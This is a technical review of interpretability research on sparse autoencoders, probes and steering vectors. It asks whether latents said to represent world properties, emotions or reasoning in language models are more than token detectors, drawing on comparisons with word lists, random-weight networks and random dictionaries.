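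### A bias test that a word list can pass

Token latents can also account for much of the success of SHIFT, the method in *Sparse Feature Circuits* for removing latents that a person judges irrelevant to a classifier's task. *Sparse Feature Circuits* tests SHIFT on a classifier meant to tell nurses from professors by their biographies. Gender matched profession perfectly in the training data, so the classifier learned to rely on gender and was only 63% accurate on balanced data. After SHIFT and some further training, its accuracy rose to 93%, matching that of a classifier trained on balanced data.

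Researchers who later repeated the experiment on Pythia 70M found that 10 of the 55 removed latents came straight from the embeddings, before the model's first layer. They compared these with the other 45, without further training:

| Latents removed | Accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76% |
| The 10 from the embeddings | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| The other 45 | 84% | 58.5% |

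The worst group is the combination of gender and profession on which the classifier makes the most mistakes. For this group, the 10 embedding latents achieved most of what all 55 did, and far more than the other 45.

The researchers also managed without latents by deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased training texts and training a new probe on layer 1. This probe was 93.7% accurate. In another model, a probe on the embeddings alone reached 92.7% after the same deletion.

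These results show that this task can't distinguish a method that finds abstract features from one that finds words. They leave open whether SHIFT works on harder tasks. A better test would require the method to separate two properties that no word list can tell apart, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it merely pleases the user.

### Maps and dates from word statistics

Probes can have the same problem even when the property they read seems to be about the world. In 2024, Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes to read the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from Llama 2. They took the results as evidence that the model has learned more than superficial statistics.

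Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on which words tend to occur near it. He represented each name by the average of its words' vectors, so there is no computation over the context.

Static embeddings predicted coordinates with an *R*² of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with 0.42 to 0.57. An *R*² of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Gurnee and Tegmark reported 0.88 to 0.91 and 0.79 to 0.84 for Llama 2. Barenholtz also tested vectors trained on Wikipedia that belong to one particular place or person, so that two towns with the same name have different vectors. On the items that have such a vector, the results were:

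| Representation | Latitude / longitude, *R*² | Median error | Year of death, *R*² | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Static vector for each place or person | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

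The static vectors predicted coordinates as well as Pythia did when measured by *R*², but Pythia's median error was half as large. *R*² depends on squared errors, so a few very large errors can lower it even when the other predictions are precise.

The score also depends mainly on getting the country right. Guessing the average coordinates of each place's country gives an *R*² of 0.96 or more. Within countries, even Llama's predictions correlated at only 0.35 with the true latitudes. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the training data, the probes on every representation predicted its places less accurately than a constant guess of that continent's average. This counts against the idea that the probes read a map whose coordinates apply everywhere.

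A lookup on the current token still can't explain what the language models do. Averaging Llama's own input embeddings over the tokens of a name gave an *R*² of only 0.53 to 0.60 for coordinates, so its layers added about 0.3. They might do this in two steps, with attention combining the tokens and an MLP retrieving facts about the place, which would amount to a lookup on the whole name. The static vectors also have an advantage, because each already belongs to the right place or person, while a model has to identify it from the name. Barenholtz claims only that these probes can't establish that language models have models of the world, not that they lack them.

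The same method reproduced part of the evidence for emotions and pain. In stories that avoided naming the emotion, averaged word vectors separated each of 12 emotions from the others with scores of 0.84 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. A story about grief still contains words that are common in other stories about grief. For pain, the word vectors scored 0.85 to 0.88 against closely matched control sentences, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for 25 language models. The comparison between pain and intense positive experiences is better evidence of computation over context. The word vectors scored only 0.66 to 0.71 on it, while Barenholtz notes that the original study reported a separation in every model.

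### The circle of months

The circles that Engels and colleagues found for days and months can also arise from word counts. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how. Word embeddings approximately encode

*M*ᵢⱼ = log(*P*ᵢⱼ / (*P*ᵢ *P*ⱼ))

where *P*ᵢ is the frequency of word *i* and *P*ⱼ that of word *j*, while *P*ᵢⱼ is how often the two occur near each other. For months, this number depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. January and February have about the same value as June and July. Karkada and colleagues prove that the strongest patterns in such a table are waves that repeat around the year. The slowest wave places month *m* at

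(*a* cos(2π*m*/12), *a* sin(2π*m*/12))

where *a* sets the size of the circle. January is then at 30 degrees, February at 60 and December at 360, next to January.

The circle does not need a large model or much text. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) recovers it from about 17 million words of Wikipedia. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle after Karkada and colleagues deleted all the counts of how often pairs of months occur together. Words such as "ski" and "beach" occur more often near some months than others, so they carry enough information about the season to produce the circle.

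A fixed table fails for the word "May" because it can't separate the month from the verb. In the Wikipedia sample, "may" occurs about six times as often as the other months because it is usually a verb. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* uses simple rules, such as checking for a number before the word, to pick out uses that seem to refer to the month, and the theory then predicts the counts better. A language model can use context instead. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer.

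These results explain where the circle could come from, but not how a model uses it. The embedding could supply the position of "Saturday" on the circle without any computation, but working out which day comes two days after Saturday, as in the experiments by Engels and colleagues, takes at least one more step.

### Latents shared across languages and images

Latents that respond to the same thing in very different forms are harder to explain as lookups on tokens. In 2024, Anthropic reported that the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet was active on mentions of the bridge in languages such as Chinese, Japanese and Russian. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

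The Golden Gate Bridge latent's response to text doesn't require much computation. A table of single tokens would be too crude, because "Golden", "gate" and "bridge" all occur in other contexts. But a table of short phrases, with an entry for the bridge's name in each language, could activate the latent correctly. The model would have to combine the tokens of the name and then look up the result, which could take as few as two steps. A stronger test would use text that describes the bridge without its name or the phrases that usually accompany it.

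A lookup table on tokens can't handle images, because a photograph of the bridge has no fixed sequence of tokens. The model has to recognise the bridge from different angles and in different light. But in many models that accept images, a separate network processes the picture before it reaches the language model. If that network has already recognised the bridge, the latent may need few steps in the language model itself. The latent's response to pictures is therefore good evidence against a surface feature, but not evidence of a long circuit in the layers where the latent was found.

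Anthropic's 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku traced how the model completed "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the circuit was the same in all three languages. Shared latents represented smallness, the request for an opposite, and largeness, while other latents tracked the language and helped select the word for the answer. When the researchers replaced the signal for "opposite" with one for "synonym", the model gave a synonym in each language.

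A table could give the same answers without the shared latents, but it would need an entry for every combination of word, operation and language. For 1,000 concepts, 20 operations and 50 languages, that is a million entries. A circuit that first converts words to concepts needs 50,000 entries for the conversion, 20,000 for the operations and 50,000 to convert the results back to words, or 120,000 in total. This saving favors sharing the operations step across languages.

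The intervention is stronger evidence than the saving, because if each language had its own table, there would be no reason to expect one shared signal to change the answer in all three. Anthropic examined only a few simple prompts in detail, so the result doesn't show how often models work this way. The circuit could also be just three lookups in sequence, from word to concept, from concept to opposite, and from opposite to word. The second and third lookups would use results that are not in the text.

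## Whether untrained networks yield the same features

Comparing a latent with a lookup table shows how much of its activity the tokens can explain. Researchers can also test whether latents reflect anything the model has learned by applying the method that found them to a network with the same layers but random weights. If the features it finds there score equally well, the scores can't be evidence of learned computation.

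*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a similar test in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional situation shown. The analysis did not correct for the number of places tested. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise give about 50 false positives.

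The paper deliberately repeats the mistake with BERT, an older language model, after giving it random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of its activity correlated with whether the review was positive. A correction for multiple tests would remove these correlations, but it doesn't help when a result is far above chance and still no better than a random network's. A probe for positive reviews might do well on a random network because "wonderful" and "dreadful" still have different vectors. A fair test therefore has to compare the trained model with a random one as well as with chance.

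### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues made this comparison for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each dictionary had 64 latents per dimension of the stream, with 32 active at a time. They used five versions of each model:

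- the trained model
- a model with all its weights, including the embeddings, replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- a model randomised in the same way, except that it kept the trained embeddings and unembedding
- the checkpoint saved before training began
- a control that kept the trained weights but received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word had a different vector every time it occurred

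For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 latents, had a language model describe them, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In the 6.9B model, the scores for the trained and three random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one.

The measures of reconstruction were also broadly similar for trained and random models. One of these is explained variance, the share of the variation in the vectors that the reconstruction captures:

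explained variance = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of the vectors)

Heap and colleagues got similar results when they trained the autoencoders on a billion tokens instead of 100 million, in the two models where they tried it. In Pythia 1B, they also trained much smaller dictionaries, with two latents per dimension and four active at a time. These reconstructed the vectors clearly worse, yet their interpretability scores were about the same. The average score is therefore a poor measure even of how well a dictionary fits the model.

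Heap and colleagues suggest that scores rise with model size because the latents in larger dictionaries are more specific, which makes them easier to recognise from a description. This could also help explain why the gap between trained and random models narrows. The residual stream has 512 dimensions in the 70M model and 4,096 in the 6.9B model, so the dictionaries have about 33,000 and 262,000 latents. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger dictionary could have a separate latent for every token.

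Many latents from random networks seem to be token detectors. One at layer 12 of the untrained 6.9B checkpoint was active on "trainers", whether the word meant sports instructors, running shoes or medical simulators. Another, at layer 28 of a randomised version, responded to the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. Automatic descriptions can make such latents seem more abstract than they are. A latent at layer 24 had the word "tasks" in all its top examples, but its description covered nouns for tasks, responsibilities and jobs in professional settings.

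Token entropy rose from layer to layer only in the trained models, so it distinguished them from the random ones better than the average score did. In the random versions of the 6.9B model, latents that were active on a wider variety of tokens generally had worse descriptions. Only the trained model had latents that were active on many different tokens and had descriptions that predicted their activity well. This is evidence that training adds features that the average score doesn't reveal, though a large lookup table could still reproduce some of them.

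### Why random layers preserve sparse structure

It may seem strange that a network with random weights has interpretable latents at all. Heap and colleagues use a toy model to show how this could happen. Suppose the vectors that enter a layer are sums of a few features,

*x* = *D* *z*

where the columns of *D* are the features' directions and *z* lists their strengths, most of which are zero. If the layer multiplies *x* by a random matrix *W*, the result is

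*W* *x* = (*W* *D*) *z*

The directions have changed from *D* to *W* *D*, but the strengths *z* are the same, so each feature is active on exactly the same text as before.

For example, suppose the direction for French text is (1, 0) and the direction for legal text is (0, 1). A random layer might turn these into (2, −1) and (1, 1). French text of strength 3 enters the layer as (3, 0) and leaves it as (6, −3), which is 3 times the new French direction. An autoencoder trained on the layer's output can learn the new directions and find latents for French and legal text, although the layer has learned nothing about either.

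Real layers also have nonlinear functions, so this argument doesn't fully cover them. Heap and colleagues passed artificial sparse data through an MLP with random weights, and the output still looked sparse. Random MLPs also seemed to create some sparse structure. When the input was noise, an autoencoder could compress the output almost as easily as when the input was sparse. Word embeddings also became easier to compress after passing through a random MLP. The researchers leave open whether preserving or creating sparse structure matters more in random transformers.

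The control with fresh noise had trained weights but no consistent vector for any word, and its latents scored near chance. This suggests that sparse structure alone isn't enough for a good interpretability score. In the fully randomised version, each word had an arbitrary but consistent vector, and this was enough for good scores in large models.

### What equal scores imply

A good score is therefore weak evidence that a latent reflects learned computation. Suppose 85% of latents in a trained model score above some threshold, and so do 80% of latents in a random one. A latent from the trained model is then only about 1.06 times as likely to pass as one from the random model (0.85/0.80).

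Equal scores also don't show that the trained model's features are shallow. A latent that takes twenty steps to compute and a detector for the word "tasks" could both score 0.85. Heap and colleagues say they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They tested only Pythia models, on one text dataset.

Besides a network with entirely random weights, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests two other comparisons: networks with only some blocks of layers randomised, and checkpoints from partway through training. Randomising only some layers could give more information about depth. If a latent at layer 20 survives when layers 5 to 19 have random weights, computing it probably doesn't require what those layers learned. If the latent disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because the random layers may have disrupted a signal that the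 trained ones would only have passed on.

### Random dictionaries for a trained model

Even when the language model is trained, the dictionary may not match the features the model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began by testing this on artificial data with known features. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each vector from about 20 of them. To match the data, they gave each dictionary 3,200 latents and set the average number active to 20.

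In the more realistic version of the test, the most common features were active in about one vector in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost exclusively the most common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. At these frequencies, the most common 7% to 9% of features account for about 50% to 60% of all the activity, so an autoencoder can reconstruct much of the data without recovering the rest.

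When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. BatchTopK, another type of sparse autoencoder, explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK's advantage may not hold in language models, where Korznikov and colleagues found that random baselines were competitive with it too. The artificial features were also independent of each other, unlike those in real text.

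For language models, nobody knows the true features. Korznikov and colleagues instead compared fully trained dictionaries with three baselines that each keep part of the dictionary random:

- In the frozen decoder, every latent has a fixed random direction. Training can change only when the latents are active.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, directions can change during training, but their cosine similarity to their random starting points must stay at 0.8 or above.
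- In the frozen encoder, the weights that read the vector are random. Training can change each latent's threshold and what it writes, but not which direction it reads.

These dictionaries were tested on four measures: reconstruction, interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing picks the latent that best separates examples of a concept from other examples, then measures how accurately that latent classifies them. Causal editing replaces some of the latents for a word such as "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about Paris, such as the language people speak there.

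The headline results put the baselines close to the trained dictionaries, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. These numbers come from different baselines, and no single baseline did equally well on everything. For BatchTopK dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 active latents, the averages over three runs were:

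| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder was the best baseline on probing but did far worse than the trained dictionary on editing. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing, and 20 of 30 on editing. So training the dictionary usually helps, though often only a little.

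The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

*d* = 0.8 *r* + 0.6 *u*

where *r* is the random starting direction and *u* is a direction at right angles to it that training can choose freely. If *u* points along a real feature, the latent's similarity to that feature is about 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of matching a given feature closely, but it can still learn a good deal about one. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637. Even then, training could contribute a part of length 0.31.

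The two decoder baselines also leave the encoder free to learn when each latent is active, which is what the descriptions describe, so their good interpretability scores are less surprising than they seem. The frozen encoder is a stricter test, and only about 30% of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7. Its probing score of 0.638 is still well above the chance level of 0.5, but with more than 70,000 random latents to choose from, some will match a concept fairly well by accident.

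All these dictionaries were built on vectors from trained language models, so even a random latent responds to whatever the model has computed. The baselines show that good scores don't prove a dictionary has found the model's own features, but they don't show how many steps those features take to compute.

### Comparison with plain clustering

Good reconstruction doesn't require several latents to be active at once. *K*-means clustering sorts vectors into *K* groups and replaces each vector with the average of its group, which amounts to using a dictionary of *K* entries with exactly one active at a time.

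In an informal experiment on two layers of Pythia 70M, a researcher compared clustering with autoencoders of the same size, about 4,000 or 16,000 entries. Clustering explained 72% to 87% of the variance, about as much as basic autoencoders, while better autoencoders often explained more than 90%. On a quick look, the clusters also seemed to group related words and contexts. The researcher first reported up to 90% for clustering, but corrected the figure after others noticed a mismatch in how the variance was calculated. Someone else later found that clustering explained about 87% of the variance on GPT-2, compared with 95% for an autoencoder with 32 active latents.

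Clustering could do this well if vectors in small models depend mostly on the current token, since thousands of clusters can cover the most common tokens. One participant in the discussion expected it to work less well in larger models, where a vector may belong to several groups at once. The researcher did not consider the corrected result evidence for or against autoencoders. An unchecked trial on random data also gave 70% to 85%, so a high figure may not require token structure.

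### Measures that separate trained networks from random ones

Other tests do find a clear difference between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues found that even interpretability scores separated the two in one-layer transformers, which fits the larger gap in small Pythia models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in the raw dimensions of a model's vectors, without training a dictionary. Its average scores were:

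| Model | Random weights | Trained | Random-weight features that reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.608 | 0.801 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.603 | 0.763 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 | 11 of 175 |

A search without preset concepts found only one candidate in the three random models, and its tokens included "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo", which have no clear theme. The random models still scored above 0.5, which the paper attributes to similarities between input embeddings that persist through the random layers.

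In models trained on board games, features can be checked against known answers. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) trained autoencoders on GPT models that had learned from chess or Othello games. It measured how well single latents matched properties of the board (coverage) and how well all the latents together could reconstruct the whole position. Autoencoders for the trained GPT models captured the board well. When the GPT models had random weights, coverage was 0.11 for chess and 0.27 for Othello, and reconstruction was 0.01 and 0.08.

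A likely reason for the difference is that a list of moves doesn't state where all the pieces are, so the model has to infer their positions. A latent that detects a single move helps little with this. Heap and colleagues caution that board games differ from language. A rare word often has a specific meaning, so a latent that detects it looks meaningful even in a random network. A useful concept in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't be rare or tied to any one move. The board-game result is therefore compatible with theirs, and suggests that random baselines do worse when the researcher tests for properties that no single token reveals.

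A more direct approach is to measure the connections between latents instead of their activity. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained one autoencoder on the input of an MLP and another on its output, then calculated how much each output latent changes when an input latent changes slightly. These numbers form a table called the Jacobian, which has up to 1,024 nonzero entries per token when 32 latents are active on each side. If most entries are close to zero, each output latent depends on only a few input latents, and the MLP's computation is easier to follow.

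Ordinary autoencoders don't aim for this, so Farnik and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = (λ / *k*²) Σ |∂*v*ᵢ / ∂*u*ⱼ|

Here *u*ⱼ and *v*ᵢ are the strengths of an input latent and an output latent, *k* is the number of active latents on each side, and λ is the weight of the penalty. A suitable λ made most connections much weaker, while reconstruction was only slightly worse and interpretability scores were about the same.

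In trained Pythia models, the Jacobians had far fewer large entries than in models with random weights. The difference was smaller with ordinary autoencoders. The penalty reduced the number of large entries much more in trained models, which suggests that it reveals structure they have learned. The Jacobian strictly describes only tiny changes, but it also predicted the effects of larger ones. When the researchers lowered an input latent by 1, from a typical strength of 2.5, the Jacobian gave nearly the right change in the output latent for 97.7% of pairs of latents.

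Farnik and colleagues describe the comparison with random models as preliminary, and their experiments used models of at most 410 million parameters. Their method covers only one MLP at a time and leaves out attention, so it can show that a single step performs structured computation, but not how many steps produce a latent.

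## Features said to represent reasoning

Word detectors are a particular problem among latents that researchers have linked to reasoning, because some words, such as "wait" and "maybe", are far more common in models' written reasoning than in other text.

### How researchers found reasoning latents

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, used such words to find latents. They trained an autoencoder with 65,536 latents on layer 19 of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that had learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. They then picked ten words that are much more common in R1's reasoning than in reference solutions to the same problems, and gave each latent the score

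score = *r* *H*⁰·⁷ − *o*

Here *r* is the latent's share of the dictionary's total activity near the ten words (from two tokens before a word to three after it), and *o* is its share everywhere else. *H* is an entropy between 0 and 1 that is highest when the latent responds equally to all ten words. The researchers inspected the 200 highest-scoring latents and kept 46 that seemed to track uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

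The researchers then steered the model with each of the 46 latents on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and tested the most promising ones further. Six of the seven latents in their published results raised accuracy on all three benchmarks. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, from 53.3% to 66.7%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the best of several latents gained four problems, and chance could explain much of that. The gains on MATH-500 were at most 2.2 percentage points, and the researchers had used the same benchmark to choose the latents.

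The 46 latents seem to depend on reasoning training. None had a close match in a dictionary for the original Llama model, and only 4% had one after that dictionary was trained further on reasoning text. When the dictionary was trained on both the reasoning model and reasoning text, 51% or 60% had a close match, depending on the order of training. However, a latent that detects phrases R1 often uses could show the same pattern, because detecting those phrases is less useful to the original model.

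Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, used contrast instead of a word list, and looked for directions without training a dictionary. GPT-4o labelled the passages in 500 chains of reasoning where a model backtracked, expressed uncertainty or tested an example. For each behaviour, the researchers computed

*u* = average activation during the behaviour − average activation overall

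Adding the backtracking vector made three models that had learned from R1 backtrack more on 50 new tasks, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. The vectors for uncertainty and example testing had similar effects. This is good evidence that the vectors influence what the models write. But the researchers measured how much of the text showed each behaviour, so a vector that mainly makes "Wait" more likely could also increase measured backtracking. They excluded early layers where the vectors were closely tied to token embeddings, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

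### Three requirements for a reasoning feature

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tests whether latents selected by contrast deserve their labels. It counts a latent as a genuine reasoning feature only if the latent

- is reliably active on text that involves reasoning, and much less active on other text
- stays inactive on other text that merely contains phrases such as "therefore"
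- stays active when a paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the reasoning

The main experiments used two Gemma 3 models and the Llama model that Galichin and colleagues had studied, with the same autoencoder. The researchers took 1,000 excerpts of up to 64 tokens from a reasoning dataset and 1,000 from general web text. For each latent, they recorded the highest activation in each excerpt and calculated Cohen's *d*:

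*d* = (mean on reasoning text − mean on web text) / pooled standard deviation

The 100 latents with the highest *d* became the candidates in each of 14 configurations, which paired seven combinations of model and layer with two reasoning datasets. The candidates' average *d* ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, so their mean activation was typically almost one standard deviation higher on reasoning text.

The latents that qualified depended heavily on the dataset. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 latents for one dataset were also in the top 100 for the other. Many candidates may therefore track the style or topic of one dataset.

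### Inserting a few tokens

To find out whether words alone could activate a candidate, the researchers identified the tokens on which it was most active and inserted some of them into web text. They usually inserted three tokens, either at the start, throughout the excerpt or in place of other words. They also tried pairs and triples of adjacent tokens. They then compared 500 excerpts with insertions to 500 without, and classified each candidate by the largest effect that any kind of insertion produced:

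| Cohen's *d* after insertion | Classification | Share of candidates across the 14 configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | Token-driven | 23% to 66% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Partially token-driven | 6% to 16% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Weakly token-driven | 14% to 25% |
| Below 0.2, or not significant | Context-dependent | 10% to 55% |

Between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded at least weakly to the tokens. In two older Gemma 2 models, 43% to 56% did, but at most 8% were fully token-driven.

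In one configuration (layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B), inserting tokens at the start of the excerpt had the largest effect for about 70% of candidate latents. A language model processes each token without access to later ones, so a latent's activation on tokens at the start can't depend on the rest of the excerpt. A few tokens are enough to activate such a latent without a longer argument.

The size of the effect is less clear. In the same configuration, the candidates' mean activation was 417 on web text, 550 after the tokens were inserted and 558 on reasoning text, while the medians were 26, 69 and 144. The tokens therefore account for nearly all of the difference in means but only about 36% of the difference in medians, probably because a few very active latents dominate the means.

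### Counterexamples written by a language model

For the context-dependent candidates, the researchers used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to search for counterexamples. It examined up to 20 candidates per configuration, for a total of 248 out of 364. Gemini received each latent's top tokens and the passages that activated it most, proposed what the latent detects, and wrote texts to test the proposal.

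A text counted as a false positive if it contained no reasoning but the latent's activation on it exceeded half of its maximum on the reasoning examples. A paraphrase of a reasoning example counted as a false negative if the latent's activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini wrote five candidates of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped early if at least three of each kind met these thresholds. It then gave a verdict on the latent.

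Latent 1123 at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, for example, was active on a passage in which the writer examines the numbers in a problem, notes that Jane has 7 stickers and gives 4 away, and decides to subtract. Gemini generated the hypothesis that the latent detects a style combining "I", words such as "first" and "next", and adverbs such as "effectively" and "thoroughly".

For a false positive, Gemini wrote about someone who "first comprehensively stocked the break room" with coffee beans and then thoroughly organised some power cables. The latent was strongly active. For a false negative, Gemini rewrote the sticker passage without the first person, explaining that the problem requires basic arithmetic and that subtracting the 4 stickers from the 7 gives the number left. The latent was almost inactive, although the calculation was the same.

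Gemini rejected all 248 candidates, 236 of them with high confidence. It also rejected all 117 candidates it examined from three other models.

These counterexamples are good evidence against labelling latent 1123 "reasoning", but a narrower label might still fit. A latent for first-person planning should respond to the original sticker passage and not to the paraphrase, because the writer is choosing an operation in the original, while the paraphrase presents a solution with that choice already made. Some of the false positives are also debatable. In one for another latent, the writer needs to wrap plates separately to pack fragile china securely, and working out steps from a goal is arguably a simple form of reasoning.

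The researchers also steered Gemma 3 12B with each of its three top candidate latents. Accuracy on AIME 2024 stayed at 26.7% with one latent and fell to 20.0% and 10.0% with the others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. These questions have four options, so 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from random guessing. The steered model probably often failed to give a usable answer, which is weak evidence about whether the latent represents reasoning.

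Galichin and colleagues obtained gains at the same relative steering strength, but they had screened 46 latents for ones that helped. The two results are therefore compatible. Some latents near reasoning words may improve a model's answers even if the latents with the largest contrast don't.

### Why a sparsity penalty can favour cues

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* also proves a theorem about why dictionaries might learn the cues that accompany reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. It models the activation during reasoning as

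*h* = *a* *v*₁ + *b* *g*

where *v*₁ is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and *a* is its strength. The vector *g* stands for everything that varies between pieces of reasoning. It is random and spreads evenly over *m* other directions, all at right angles to each other and to the cue. On average, its squared length is 1, so *b* sets the strength of the varied part.

The theorem assumes that the dictionary already has one latent for each of these directions. It then asks which strengths minimise the squared error plus an L1 penalty of weight λ. The best solution moves every strength towards zero by λ/2, and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue loses λ/2 once. The varied part consists of many small strengths, each typically about *b*/√*m*, and most of these vanish if *m* is large. The expected share of the varied part's squared length that survives is at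 most

√(2/π) × e^(−*u*²/2) / *u*, with *u* = λ√*m* / (2*b*)

Suppose that *a* and *b* are both 1 and λ is 0.4. With 100 other directions, *u* is 2, and at most 5.4% of the varied part survives. With 400 other directions, *u* is 4, and at most about 0.007% survives. The cue keeps a strength of 0.8 in both cases.

A similar result holds for TopK. If only 32 latents can be active at once and the varied part spreads over 10,000 directions, the dictionary recovers at most about 7% of it.

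The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that reasoning spreads evenly over all 100 directions. If each piece of reasoning used only one direction, at strength 1, the penalty would leave that direction at 0.8, the same as the cue. Real reasoning might well be like this, with one direction for comparing two quantities and another for checking a result. The researchers present the model as a simplified motivation for their experiments. It also leaves out how training chooses the dictionary, so it shows that a dictionary can miss reasoning in this way but doesn't establish whether real dictionaries do.

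### Limits of the negative result

The experiments are strong evidence that contrast alone doesn't identify reasoning latents. They are weaker evidence that no such latents exist.

One reason is that the selection used excerpts of at most 64 tokens, while a chain of reasoning for a hard mathematics problem can run to thousands. A latent that activates when a new result contradicts one from 500 tokens earlier would be unlikely to qualify.

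Selection by Cohen's *d* also favours common cues over rare reasoning steps. Suppose a latent is active, always at strength 1, in 2% of reasoning excerpts and never in web text. Although it is perfectly specific, its *d* is only about 0.2, below the researchers' minimum of 0.3. A latent that is active in 50% of reasoning excerpts and 10% of web excerpts has a *d* of about 0.97. Only the second latent would become a candidate, even if it detected "let me" and the first detected a particular kind of deduction.

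The search for counterexamples is also a severe test. Each counterexample has to meet a demanding activation threshold, but Gemini could try up to 50 texts of each kind, and the search ended after three successes of each. A latent that works well on ordinary text could fail this test. It would help to know how many latents for concrete things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, pass it. Gemini also proposed the explanations, wrote the texts and gave the verdicts, so a mistaken idea of what counts as reasoning could affect every stage. The activations came from the model under study and don't depend on Gemini's judgement.

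The researchers tested latents one at a time. They acknowledge that a model could spread information about reasoning over many latents, or that a single latent could combine this information with a cue.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues looked for broader patterns by averaging activations over whole sentences of reasoning (*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, 2025). Their final dictionaries had only 5 to 15 latents. They trained one of these dictionaries with five random seeds, and about 93% of its latents matched between runs, far more than in large dictionaries.

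They then learned a steering vector for each latent and used the vectors to make a base model, which had no special reasoning training, behave like a reasoning model. They ran the two models side by side. Wherever the models predicted different next tokens, the latent most active in the reasoning model determined which vector to add to the base model.

This recovered about 76% of the difference in mathematics scores between the two models when the reasoning model had learned by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, but only 11% when it had learned by imitating another model's written reasoning. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while imitation adds new ones. This fits the finding that the 46 reasoning latents were missing from the original Llama model, since the reasoning version had learned by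 imitation.

There are too few vectors for the base model to be receiving the answers through them. But a vector might still act as a cue, for example by making the base model write "Wait" at the right moment, after which the model checks its work over the following tokens. The timing comes from the reasoning model, so the experiment doesn't show how much computation is needed to determine it.

### What a cue detector leaves open

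A latent that responds to cue words doesn't show that the model lacks deeper reasoning. In the theorem, the activation vector contains the varied part by assumption, and only the dictionary loses it. The model's later layers read the original vector, so they could still use the varied part.

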